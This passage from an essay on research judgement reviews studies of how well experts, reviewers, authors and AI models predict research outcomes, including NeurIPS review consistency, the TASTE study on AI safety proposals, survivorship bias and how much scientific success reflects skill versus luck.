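Some reviewers were also excited about work that nobody did. One AI-generated idea was to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher assigned the idea replaced the native speakers with an automatic rating, as other participants did to save money and time. A later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. Six AI-generated ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, and no human ideas did. But Si and colleagues found much the same gap when they left out those six, so impractical plans explain only a small part of it.

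Wen and colleagues later tested their trained model on 33 comparisons from this group of projects, each between a new idea and an existing method. It was right on 21, or 63.6 per cent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the model can judge untried ideas.

### Predictions that experts make well

Experts have a better record at predicting whether published findings will hold up. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues repeated 21 experiments published in those journals between 2010 and 2015. When a paper reported several studies, they took the first with a statistically significant effect and tried to reproduce its most important result. Eight of the 21 attempts failed to find significant evidence for the original finding, and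 the effects in the repeat experiments were on average about half the original size.

Other researchers had bet on the outcomes in prediction markets, where people trade a contract that pays, say, one dollar if a particular study replicates. Someone who thinks the study has an 80 per cent chance of replicating should be willing to pay up to 80 cents, so the market price can serve as the group's estimate of the probability. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), the traders were "very accurate" in predicting which findings would replicate.

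Such predictions are useful only if they beat the base rate. Thirteen of the 21 findings replicated, so somebody who predicted success every time would have been right 62 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the experiments. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* reports base rates from 39 to 62 per cent for large replication projects in these fields, four of which ran prediction markets. Researchers have begun to use these markets to choose which studies to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on 41 online experiments to test whether prices could guide that choice.

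Neuroscientists can also predict results better than chance. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different main result. For example, they might swap the roles of two brain regions, or change a decrease to an increase, and then adjust the rest of the text to fit. The 171 neuroscientists in the study chose the real version 63.4 per cent of the time. With just over 1,000 answers, this is too far above 50 per cent to be luck.

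Language models averaged 81.4 per cent on the same task. Luo and colleagues checked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. The models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the altered results, so they had been using the background and methods as well. As in machine learning, the results were more predictable than you would expect from the human scores alone.

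People were also more often right when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, but the term usually also requires that people's stated confidence match how often they are right. Someone who was 95 per cent sure of their best guesses and 85 per cent sure of the others could be right only 70 and 60 per cent of the time. Their confidence would help you decide which guesses to rely on, but it would greatly overstate how often those guesses were right.

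### What makes some predictions easier

These experiments used different measures, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the table shows how much the tasks differ.

| Experiment | What people judged | Result | Result from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two published methods scored better | Majority right on 48.9% | 50% |
| Si and colleagues | How effective an untried idea would be | Correlation of 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas | Correlation of 0 |
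| Camerer and colleagues | Whether a published finding would replicate | Markets "very accurate" | 62% by always predicting success |
| Luo and colleagues | Which version of an abstract was real | 63.4% right | 50% |

One difference is that a trader deciding whether a finding will replicate only has to judge whether to believe an existing result, while a reviewer of an untried idea has no result to examine. The trader can read the original paper and consider its claim, sample size and strength of evidence. If 30 students supposedly changed their behaviour dramatically after a trivial intervention, many researchers will be suspicious, and often rightly.

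Luo and colleagues' participants had even more help, because one of the two versions they saw contained the right answer. They could check each version against the methods, the background and whatever else they knew about the brain, and a false result may clash with any of these. Wen and colleagues argue that this makes the task much easier than theirs, and point out that even a small language model can exceed 80 per cent on it after some training. Wen and colleagues' judges had two plausible descriptions of methods and no results to compare with what they knew.

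The size of the differences probably matters too. In replication projects, the task is often to separate real effects from effects that are tiny or don't exist. Two published methods for the same benchmark may differ by a point or two, and the winner can depend on details that a short description leaves out, such as how carefully someone adjusted the settings. The social science findings had also been published, in two very selective journals, so publication alone doesn't explain why the benchmark task was harder. The journals had accepted some false findings along with the true ones, which left a large difference for traders to detect.

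The way the traders gave their answers may also have helped them. In a market, someone with good reason to doubt a finding can bet more against it, and someone who knows nothing about it can stay out. In Wen and colleagues' majority vote, a guess counted as much as a confident answer. Letting people weight their own votes helps only if confident answers are right more often, as they were among the neuroscientists.

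The student choosing between two projects faces a task most like the one in Si and colleagues' experiment, which is also among those with the least evidence of human skill. But the student has spent weeks with the odd learning curve, while a reviewer gets a written proposal for someone else's idea. The student can also change direction when an early experiment fails, which Si and colleagues had to forbid because they wanted to know how good the original ideas were. Real projects often succeed because someone notices early that the plan is wrong, so a researcher with poor first hunches might still do well by correcting them quickly, an ability that none of these experiments measures.

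### Whose forecasts are more accurate

If successful researchers have better intuitions, their forecasts should be more accurate than other people's. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) tested this in economics by having academic experts and non-experts forecast the results of an experiment. Participants in the experiment did a task that required effort, under 15 conditions. Some conditions varied the pay for each unit of work, while others tried to motivate people in ways suggested by behavioural economics.

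Among the experts, accuracy was not correlated with citations, academic rank, field or experience with the context. How well an expert did on other forecasts did help to predict their accuracy, as did measures of effort and confidence.

This is a serious problem for the idea that success indicates good intuition, but the evidence is narrow. The experts were all academics, so the comparison leaves out most of the range between a beginner and an eminent scientist. They were also forecasting how strangers would respond to incentives, not which problem in their own speciality would be worth two years of work. Luo and colleagues' results offer a small hint that close knowledge of a subject, as distinct from fame, matters. When they counted only the answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the abstract in question, accuracy rose from 63.4 to 66.2 per cent.

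In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, experts as a group forecast results more accurately than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the 15 conditions. This matters for research because choosing a project mostly means ranking the options. A supervisor might know far better than a student how long projects take and how large an improvement to expect, yet be no more likely to pick the better of two projects.

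Averaging helped a great deal. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and beat 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. To see why averaging can work so well, let y be the true result, fᵢ each person's forecast and f̄ the average forecast. Then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The left side, the squared error of the average forecast, equals the typical squared error of the individuals minus a term for how much they disagree. Averaging therefore removes only the errors that people don't share. Suppose the true result is 2,000 units of work and two people forecast 1,700 and 2,200. Their average is 1,950, which is only 50 away, because one guessed too low and the other too high. If they had forecast 2,200 and 2,300, their individual errors would have been the same size, but the average would have been off by 250 because both guessed too high.

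This may be why pooling opinions helped much more in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment than in Wen and colleagues'. If five researchers all like the more mathematical method, asking all five gives you little more than asking one. And if each has almost no information about which method will win, a majority vote will be only slightly more accurate than one researcher's guess.

DellaVigna and Pope later varied a simple button-pushing task to see whether its results would hold up under different conditions. Chicago Booth's *Why experts are often bad at predicting test results* reports that the results were generally trustworthy, but the experts' forecasts of them were not. Pope concluded that people are worse than they assume at forecasting results and at judging which will generalise.

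## How far researchers agree on what is good

A forecasting experiment compares forecasts with results, but many research judgements have no result to compare them with. Nobody can yet check whether a safety proposal would work on a future AI system, and researchers have no accepted measure of how good even a finished paper is. They can still measure agreement, which is how often different judges of the same idea reach the same verdict, or how close their verdicts are. Agreement is different from accuracy, but with a few assumptions you can use it to estimate accuracy.

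### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two judges rate a large pile of ideas. Each rating reflects the idea's true quality plus an error. The judges are equally accurate, and their errors are unrelated to each other and to quality. Their ratings then rise and fall together only because both follow quality. If a is the correlation between each judge's ratings and true quality, the correlation between the two judges is

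r = a × a = a².

So if two judges' ratings correlate at 0.25 with each other, each judge's ratings correlate at √0.25, or 0.5, with quality. Judges who seem to agree on very little can therefore still be quite informative.

Averaging several judges helps more than you might expect. If each judge's ratings have a variance (spread) of 1, a share r of it comes from quality and the remaining 1 − r is error. Averaging k judges leaves the quality part alone and shrinks the error part to (1 − r)/k, so the average has a correlation with quality of

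√( r ÷ [ r + (1 − r)/k ] ).

With r = 0.25, this gives 0.76 for four judges.

The doubtful assumption is that judges' errors are independent. Researchers in a field read the same papers and pick up the same fashions, such as the liking for mathematical methods that Wen and colleagues' judges seem to have shared. Suppose that quality accounts for only 0.10 of the 0.25 and a shared fashion accounts for the other 0.15. The table compares the correlation with quality in this case with the correlation when errors are independent.

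| Judges averaged | Independent errors | Shared fashion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.63 |

You can't use the ratings to tell these cases apart, because the judges agree equally well in both. As with averaged forecasts, adding judges doesn't remove an error they share.

Low agreement can also make judges look less accurate than they are when they assess different things. Suppose an idea's quality depends equally on its novelty and its feasibility, which vary independently. One judge rates only novelty and the other only feasibility, both without error. Their ratings are uncorrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and their average ranks the ideas perfectly.

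### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice tested how far its review committees agree. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly picked about a tenth of the submissions and had two independent committees review each one. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with about five times as many papers. The results in the table come from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

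| Measure | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The random figure for 2021 assumes that each committee accepts papers at random at a rate of 22.7 per cent, the average in the experiment. Two such committees would disagree on 35.1 per cent of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed less often, but their results were closer to chance than to full agreement.

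Disagreeing on a quarter of papers and replacing half of the accepted ones describe the same result. The first sounds much milder because both committees rejected most papers, which lowers the overall rate of disagreement. Before the 2014 results were in, Cortes had forecast 25 per cent disagreement and Lawrence 20 per cent. Most of the public discussion was about the finding that only half the accepted papers would have stayed the same.

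The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or "spotlights", the conference's marks of distinction, and the other recommended 25. Only three papers were on both lists, and chance alone would have produced about one. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that these choices also depend on things like how many people a paper will interest. The low agreement is still a bad sign for research taste, because someone choosing a project usually wants the best of several decent ideas.

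Some split decisions involved no real dispute. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers of these 203 papers what the other committee had written, and received feedback on 99 of them. In 48 per cent of the responses, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 per cent the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7 per cent thought the other committee had been right. Some committees had missed a concrete problem that the other found, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

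For 50 papers, the authors complicated the experiment by replying only to the committee that had given them higher scores. This probably had little effect on the split decisions, since only two of those papers were accepted.

If the committees' errors are independent, the square-root rule implies that a correlation of 0.59 between committees gives each committee's average score a correlation of about 0.77 with quality. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) uses the 2021 result to calculate a lower correlation between single reviewers, about 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers or 0.32 if it had three. A single reviewer's score would then have a correlation of between 0.51 and 0.57 with quality.

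Cortes and Lawrence got a higher figure for 2014 with a different method. They fitted a statistical model to about 6,000 review scores and corrected for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous. About half of the remaining variation was opinion that a paper's other reviewers didn't share, which implies a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees, but the 0.50 is for single reviewers and the 0.55 is for averages. If single reviewers had a correlation of 0.50, the average scores of two three-person committees should have a correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between committees implies only 0.29 between single reviewers.

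So reviewers on the same committee seem to have agreed with each other more than with reviewers on the other committee, possibly because they discussed the papers and adjusted their scores. Similarly, if a student asked two members of one research group about an idea after the group had discussed it over lunch, some of their agreement would come from that discussion.

I haven't found a later repeat of these two experiments, and Huang writes that they are the only ones that directly measured how often a new set of reviewers would change a decision.

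NeurIPS submissions have since grown from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026).

Huang tried to fill the gap by simulating second committees from the public reviews of ICLR, another large machine learning conference. For 2017 to 2025, Huang estimates that new reviewers would change the decision on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no robust trend as the conference grew. These figures may be somewhat low, because when Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it gave 21.9 per cent disagreement with four reviewers per committee, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6 per cent.

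### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence warn that "Consistency does not imply correctness." Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If committees make mistakes, Cortes and Lawrence would rather the mistakes varied, so that one kind of paper isn't always rejected.

The warning matters more now that language models can review papers. *APRES* (2026) found in tests that committees of language models were more consistent than the human committees at NeurIPS. But models trained on much the same text may share the same biases, so their consistency is weak evidence that they are right.

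To get some idea of whether the 2014 reviewers had been right, Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations seven years later. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

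Some of this difference would appear even if reviewers judged accepted and rejected papers equally well. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens the correlation with citations. If scores and citations followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, the correlation would be about 0.15 among the top quarter by score and 0.22 among the rest. The actual correlation for rejected papers matches this estimate, but the one for accepted papers is about two standard errors below it. The narrow range therefore probably explains only part of the reviewers' failure with accepted papers.

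Reviewers predicted citations a little better when the conference asked them directly about impact, with a correlation of 0.16 between their impact scores and the citations of accepted papers. Their confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation with citations, 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and are also easier to build on.

At least 427 of the rejected papers appeared in other venues, and the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are an imperfect check, though, because they partly measure fashion. If reviewers and later readers liked the same fashionable topics, scores would predict citations even if neither measured quality.

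### Authors' estimates of their own papers

Authors who submitted to NeurIPS in 2021 overestimated their chances of acceptance as a group, even though authors know their papers better than any reviewer does. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked them to estimate the chance that each paper would be accepted, and told them that the conference had accepted about 21 per cent of submissions over the previous four years. The median estimate was 70 per cent, and the conference accepted 25.8 per cent.

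Authors who gave their papers a chance of 35 per cent or less were well calibrated. Above that, their estimates had no relation to what happened, so a paper whose author was 90 per cent sure did no better than one whose author was 50 per cent sure. In more than one response in 20, the author put the chance at 100 per cent.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared authors by seniority, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). Lower scores are better. Authors whom the conference had invited to review scored 0.36, and those it had invited to oversee reviewers scored 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance. Despite years of experience with the review process, even the senior researchers would have predicted the fate of their own papers better by giving the 21 per cent base rate stated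 in the question, which would have scored about 0.19.

Only 27 per cent of the possible responses came in, and some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers. But the gap is so large that authors were probably not well calibrated.

Authors with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34 per cent of the time. Co-authors disagreed about which of two joint papers was better almost as often, 32 per cent of the time, so the mismatch is not necessarily the reviewers' fault.

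Rastogi and colleagues suggest that ranking papers objectively may be fundamentally hard or even impossible. The co-authors' disagreement is consistent with this, but they may also disagree because one paper is only slightly better and the difference is hard to see, or because each prefers the paper they did more of the work on.

### Judging AI safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked researchers to judge AI safety projects that nobody had started, whereas the NeurIPS reviewers and authors judged finished papers. Judging unstarted projects is closer to the choice a junior researcher faces. The study collected these human judgements to test how AI models' judgements of the same kind of proposal compared.

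Baig and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each set of three, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not been part of the same discussion.

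The first judgements agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely more than coin flips would. If each judge picks the better proposal with probability p, and their errors are independent, two judges agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 53 per cent would mean that each judge is right about 62 per cent of the time. But with 370 comparisons, the true agreement could easily be anywhere from 48 to 58 per cent, so the judges could be guessing or right as often as 70 per cent of the time. Agreement near 50 per cent is a poor guide to accuracy because a small change in agreement corresponds to a large change in how often each judge is right.

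Discussion alone did not improve overall agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgements, from 59 per cent before discussion to 68 per cent after it, and the second figure is based on only 65 comparisons. People therefore seem to have had some sense of when they knew the answer, at least after a colleague had challenged them.

Baig and colleagues built their test from the clearest cases. They kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time. Because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research, this figure measures agreement, though they call it the accuracy of expert researchers.

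The 77 per cent figure doesn't describe ordinary decisions, because the filters removed most of them. After discussion, there were 353 comparisons between proposals that answered the same question. The researcher was strongly confident and the gap was at least two points in fewer than 20 of these, or about 1 in 20. In most of the 92 pairs in the final test, the two proposals answered different questions. A student with two plausible projects and no strong conviction is in the group where agreement was near 50 per cent.

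The estimate is also fairly fragile. It ranges from 70 to 82 per cent depending on which pairs are removed to limit repeated proposals, and one researcher supplied about 40 per cent of the answers. But researchers may agree more about real ideas than the first judgements suggest, because a language model had already screened the proposals in several rounds and probably removed many that everyone would have rejected.

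In a comment on *TASTE*, a reader calculated that the judges had about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. A researcher choosing a real project would usually spend longer and look up earlier work.

### How AI models did

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 per cent of the time. With 92 pairs, that is only narrowly better than chance. The other models scored as low as about 41 per cent, and none was clearly better than chance. Fable 5 scored 48 per cent when it did little reasoning and 60 per cent when it did the most.

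Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although judges had instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

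A low score here means that a model's judgements differ from these researchers' preferences. The model may still be a good judge of research, since it would lose points for correctly giving low ratings to work that was only fashionable among safety researchers. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier judgements, the models often looked for techniques that particular researchers liked, which could also raise their scores without making them better at judging research.

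### Why the safety researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause.

| Cause | Share | Type |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Error |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Error |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Unclear task |
| It was unclear how far proposals answered the question | 5% | Unclear task |
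| They had different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work | 23% | Expectation |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | Value |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unclassified |

Misreadings and missed papers account for 26 per cent of the disagreements, and a careful colleague can correct these errors in a minute. Clearer proposals and instructions would prevent another 11 per cent.

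Different expectations and values account for 44 per cent, and expertise doesn't remove these differences. Two researchers can read the same proposal correctly, know all the same papers, and still disagree about whether a technique that works on today's models will work on later ones. One of them may well be wrong, but they need an experiment to find out which.

Even knowing how a project turned out wouldn't settle a disagreement about values. Suppose two mentors agree that studying the student's odd learning curve has a three-in-ten chance of leading to a modest discovery, and that the small improvement to the training method will almost certainly work. One may still prefer studying the curve because she cares more about understanding networks, while the other prefers the safer project. Neither is mistaken, and by asking a third mentor the student would learn only which preference is more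 common.

The shares are rough, since they come from ten people's conversations. They also leave out errors that both researchers made. If neither knew that somebody had already done the proposed experiment, their shared mistake counted as agreement.

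## What success shows about judgement

When two researchers disagree about which project matters more, siding with the more successful one makes sense if success is good evidence of judgement. Citations and academic rank did not predict forecasting accuracy among the economists in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, but forecasting is only one part of research, and it is hard to believe that people build great careers without judging better than others. It is difficult to work out how much better, because famous researchers are an unusual sample and some of their success was luck.

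### An invented profession

Suppose 10,000 people start research careers and 9,000 of them trust their intuition. Suppose also that trusting it halves a person's chance of becoming famous, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Then 90 of the people who trusted their intuition become famous, along with 20 of those who didn't. If you interviewed all 110, 82 per cent would truthfully report that they had trusted their intuition, but anyone who copied them would halve their chance of fame.

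The clue is that 82 is less than 90. Trusting intuition is less common among the famous than among everyone who started. You can write this in terms of odds, meaning the number of people who trusted their intuition for each one who didn't:

odds among the famous = odds among all entrants × relative chance of fame.

In the invented profession, this becomes 4.5 = 9 × 0.5. Interviews with famous people give you only the 4.5. The table shows how much the conclusion changes if the interview results stay the same but the share of entrants who trusted their intuition is different.

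| Entrants who trusted their intuition | Their chance of fame, compared with other entrants |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 times as high |
| 75% | 1.5 times as high |
| 82% | The same |
| 90% | Half as high |
| 95% | About a quarter as high |

To expose the error, you need to know either what share of all entrants trusted their intuition, or how often people became famous among those who trusted it and among those who didn't. Both require information about people who never became famous, which famous scientists can't supply from memory. They know what they did and perhaps what a few dozen colleagues did, but most of the colleagues they still see are those who stayed in research, rather than those who followed a bad hunch for years and then left.

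Researchers could collect the figures without tracking down all 10,000 people. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) note that when success is very rare, researchers can study many of the successes and a small random sample of everyone else, then correct for having sampled the two groups differently. Even that would only show whether trusting intuition is correlated with fame. For example, people who trust their intuition might also have had worse training, and that might be what held them back.

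People who write success stories also select when they choose which feature to write about. Lifchits and colleagues imagine 17 successes, six of which share a feature. A writer who picks five of the 17 can easily end up with four that have it, even though the feature is more common among failures. Scientific careers have many features to choose from, so you could find a few great scientists who read very little, a few who ignored their supervisors and a few who kept their office doors open, and write a convincing lecture about any of these habits.

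### Warned readers

Lifchits and colleagues tested whether people discount such stories once they know how the author chose the examples. Their experiment used "unicorns", start-up companies valued at more than a billion dollars. One group saw five unicorns with the names of founders who had graduated from college. Another saw the same companies with the names of co-founders who had dropped out. A third saw no examples. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout would found a unicorn, and could win a dollar.

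Before betting, participants who had seen examples answered questions to check that they knew the examples were one-sided and that opposite ones existed. Lifchits and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a check, which reduced the sample from 1,650 to 1,317. Of those who had seen graduates, 87 per cent bet on the graduate, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen dropouts and 47 per cent of those who had seen no examples. The examples gave participants almost no reason to prefer either kind of founder, since the same five companies could illustrate both cases.

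Of those who saw graduates, 85 per cent said they were at least fairly confident, as did 78 per cent of those who saw dropouts. This makes it less likely that offering only two options exaggerated the effect. If most people had no idea which founder to pick, a very slight nudge could have tipped many of them. Many also made up reasons for their bets, such as that graduates are persistent or that dropouts are creative, although the experimenters had offered no explanation.

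The participants were online workers answering a question about business with nothing at stake. The size of the effect may not carry over to a doctoral student deciding what to do with the next four years, who has more reason to think carefully. But the participants saw only a list of names, while a student who listens to Hinton hears a vivid story in which almost everyone was wrong and he was right. A warning about survivorship bias probably won't cancel the effect of that story.

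### Regression to the mean

Even with a complete list of entrants, you couldn't read someone's skill directly from their success. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that both follow bell curves. If skill explains a share h of the variation in success, the correlation between them is √h, and

expected skill = √h × success.

Someone at the 99.9th percentile of success is about 3.1 standard deviations above average. If skill explains a quarter of the variation in success, the correlation between the two is 0.5, so this person's expected skill is only about 1.5 standard deviations above average. That is near the 94th percentile, which means about one in sixteen people is at least that skilled.

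The result depends heavily on the share. The table gives the results for other shares, and also the chance that this very successful person is in the top 1 per cent for skill.

| Share of success explained by skill | Expected skill (standard deviations above average) | Percentile of that skill | Chance of being in the top 1% for skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 84th | 8% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 94th | 18% |
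| 50% | 2.2 | 99th | 42% |
| 75% | 2.7 | 99.6th | 76% |

Suppose a student has to choose between this famous scientist's judgement and that of a local supervisor whose success is one standard deviation above average. The supervisor is more skilled about one time in five if skill explains a quarter of success, and about one time in 14 if it explains half. The famous scientist is probably more skilled in both cases, but the advantage is small enough that other things, such as knowing the student's project well, could easily outweigh it.

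Skill also includes much more than judgement about projects, such as writing clearly, programming well and recruiting good students. Suppose judgement has a correlation of 0.5 with overall skill and contributes to success only through it. If skill still explains a quarter of the variance in success, its correlation with success is 0.5, so the correlation between judgement and success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The one-in-a-thousand scientist's expected judgement is then only 0.8 standard deviations above average, near the 78th percentile.

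### How much of success is luck

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues made the best-known attempt to separate luck from lasting ability in science. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

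Scientists tend to publish their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but the number of papers they publish each year can explain this. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts within each career and kept the publication dates the same, the most cited papers came at about the same times as before. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that this explanation held in all but one of the several groups of scientists it tested. The exception was a group of academics whose careers were lined up by the year they received tenure, so incentives may sometimes affect the timing.

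This counts somewhat against the idea that research taste keeps improving with experience. If it did, scientists' best papers should come near the end of the sequence more often than near the beginning. But most of the improvement may happen in the first few years, before it could have much effect on a long list of papers. Or scientists may choose projects better as they get older but have less time to do the work themselves. Citations are also a crude measure of whether a project was well chosen.

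A random order doesn't mean that all scientists are equally good. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper by every physicist drew its citations from the same distribution, so that scientists differed only in how many papers they wrote. Real physicists differed by much more than this model predicted. They then tried

citations = Q × p,

where Q is a number that stays fixed for each scientist and p is luck, which varies from paper to paper in the same way for everyone. This fitted much better. Three physicists who had each published about 100 papers had Q values of about 10, 3.3 and 1.5. With equal luck, a paper by the physicist with the highest Q would get nearly seven times as many citations as one by the physicist with the lowest.

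Q also stayed fairly stable. Sinatra and colleagues calculated it separately for the first and second halves of 823 long careers, and in 95 per cent of them the difference was no larger than chance would produce. A scientist with a stable average can still have good and bad periods. The best paper could fall anywhere in a career and still have the next-best papers close to it. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) examines these changes within a career, which the Q-model was not mainly designed to capture.

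You can estimate the share in the regression table from the fitted model. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the variance of Q is 0.21 and that of luck is 0.93. For a single paper, Q therefore explains 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.93), or 18 per cent, of the variation in citations. Luck partly cancels out over several papers, so the share rises when you judge a scientist by more papers. The estimates below assume that everyone has written 20 papers and that luck on one paper is independent of luck on the others.

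| Measure of success | Variance due to luck | Share explained by Q |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of one paper | 0.93 | 18% |
| Citations of the best of 20 papers | About 0.26 | About 45% |
| Average over 20 papers | About 0.05 | About 82% |

So a share of one quarter is reasonable for somebody famous for a single result, but much too low for somebody who has produced good work for decades. This supports Hamming's argument that repeated success is hard to explain by luck alone, so a scientist's tenth-best paper is more informative about them than their best-known one.

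### Whether lasting success means good judgement

Q measures how consistently a scientist succeeds, and there are several ways to succeed consistently. Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as the ability to take advantage of available knowledge. In their model, scientists pick projects at random and then improve them by a factor of Q. Taken literally, this would mean that the best physicists were no better than anyone else at choosing problems, only at carrying out the work.

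But their data can't establish that. The model defines luck as working the same way for everyone, so if a physicist always chose unusually promising problems, the extra citations would raise that physicist's Q. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected other characteristics of a scientist, and that they don't know how Q depends on education, institution or the size of the field. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), which applies the model to other kinds of work, also defines Q by the success of a person's earlier works.

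Reputation could also produce a high Q. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed this by simulating 1,000 equally talented scientists who each published 25 papers. They mostly copied their citations from other recent papers, and were more likely to copy a citation if its author already had many. After 20 rounds, representing ten years, at least one scientist had written three or more of the 25 most cited papers in more than half of the simulations. By chance alone, this would happen about 0.2 per cent of the time.

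Scientists do copy citations. Simkin's earlier work with Vwani Roychowdhury traced identical misprints from one reference list to another and estimated that about 80 per cent of citations are copied. He also mentions a made-up reference in a publisher's formatting template, which received 400 citations. Some people had used the template and forgotten to delete the reference, and others had apparently copied it from someone else's reference list.

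Simkin's result is a good reason not to equate Q with talent, but it doesn't show that talent is unimportant. His simulated scientists published all their papers at the start, so the simulation can't show whether copying would also make Q stable from one half of a career to the other. He also found that 27 per cent of winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, were among the most cited 0.93 per cent of mathematicians. He concluded that this could not have happened if people cited papers completely at random.

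The physicists whom Sinatra and colleagues studied also all had careers of at least 20 years, so the study leaves out people who published a few papers and left. Those people may have had lower Q values on average, in which case skill would explain more of the variation among everyone who starts than among those who stay. Or they may have had bad luck with their first papers. Without their records, we can't tell which, and a student can't learn what separates people who make it from people who don't.

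### When the most successful are not the most skilled

The regression calculation lowers your estimate of famous people's skill, but if luck is equally strong for everyone, more successful people still rank higher in average skill. Denrell and Liu (2012) showed in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that this ranking can change when one success makes the next more likely. In science, an early success can bring funding, better students and more attention for the next paper, so a little luck may grow into a large advantage. Denrell summarises the result by saying that extreme performance is then a sign that this rich-get-richer process was strong.

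Suppose, as a simplified example, that success is skill plus luck, and that skill has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. Nine in ten researchers work in quiet areas, where luck has a standard deviation of 0.5. The rest work in areas where early success leads to more success, so luck has a standard deviation of 3. If you know how successful someone is but not which kind of area they work in, their expected skill is as follows:

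| Success | Expected skill | Chance that the person works in a snowballing area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 26% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 48% |
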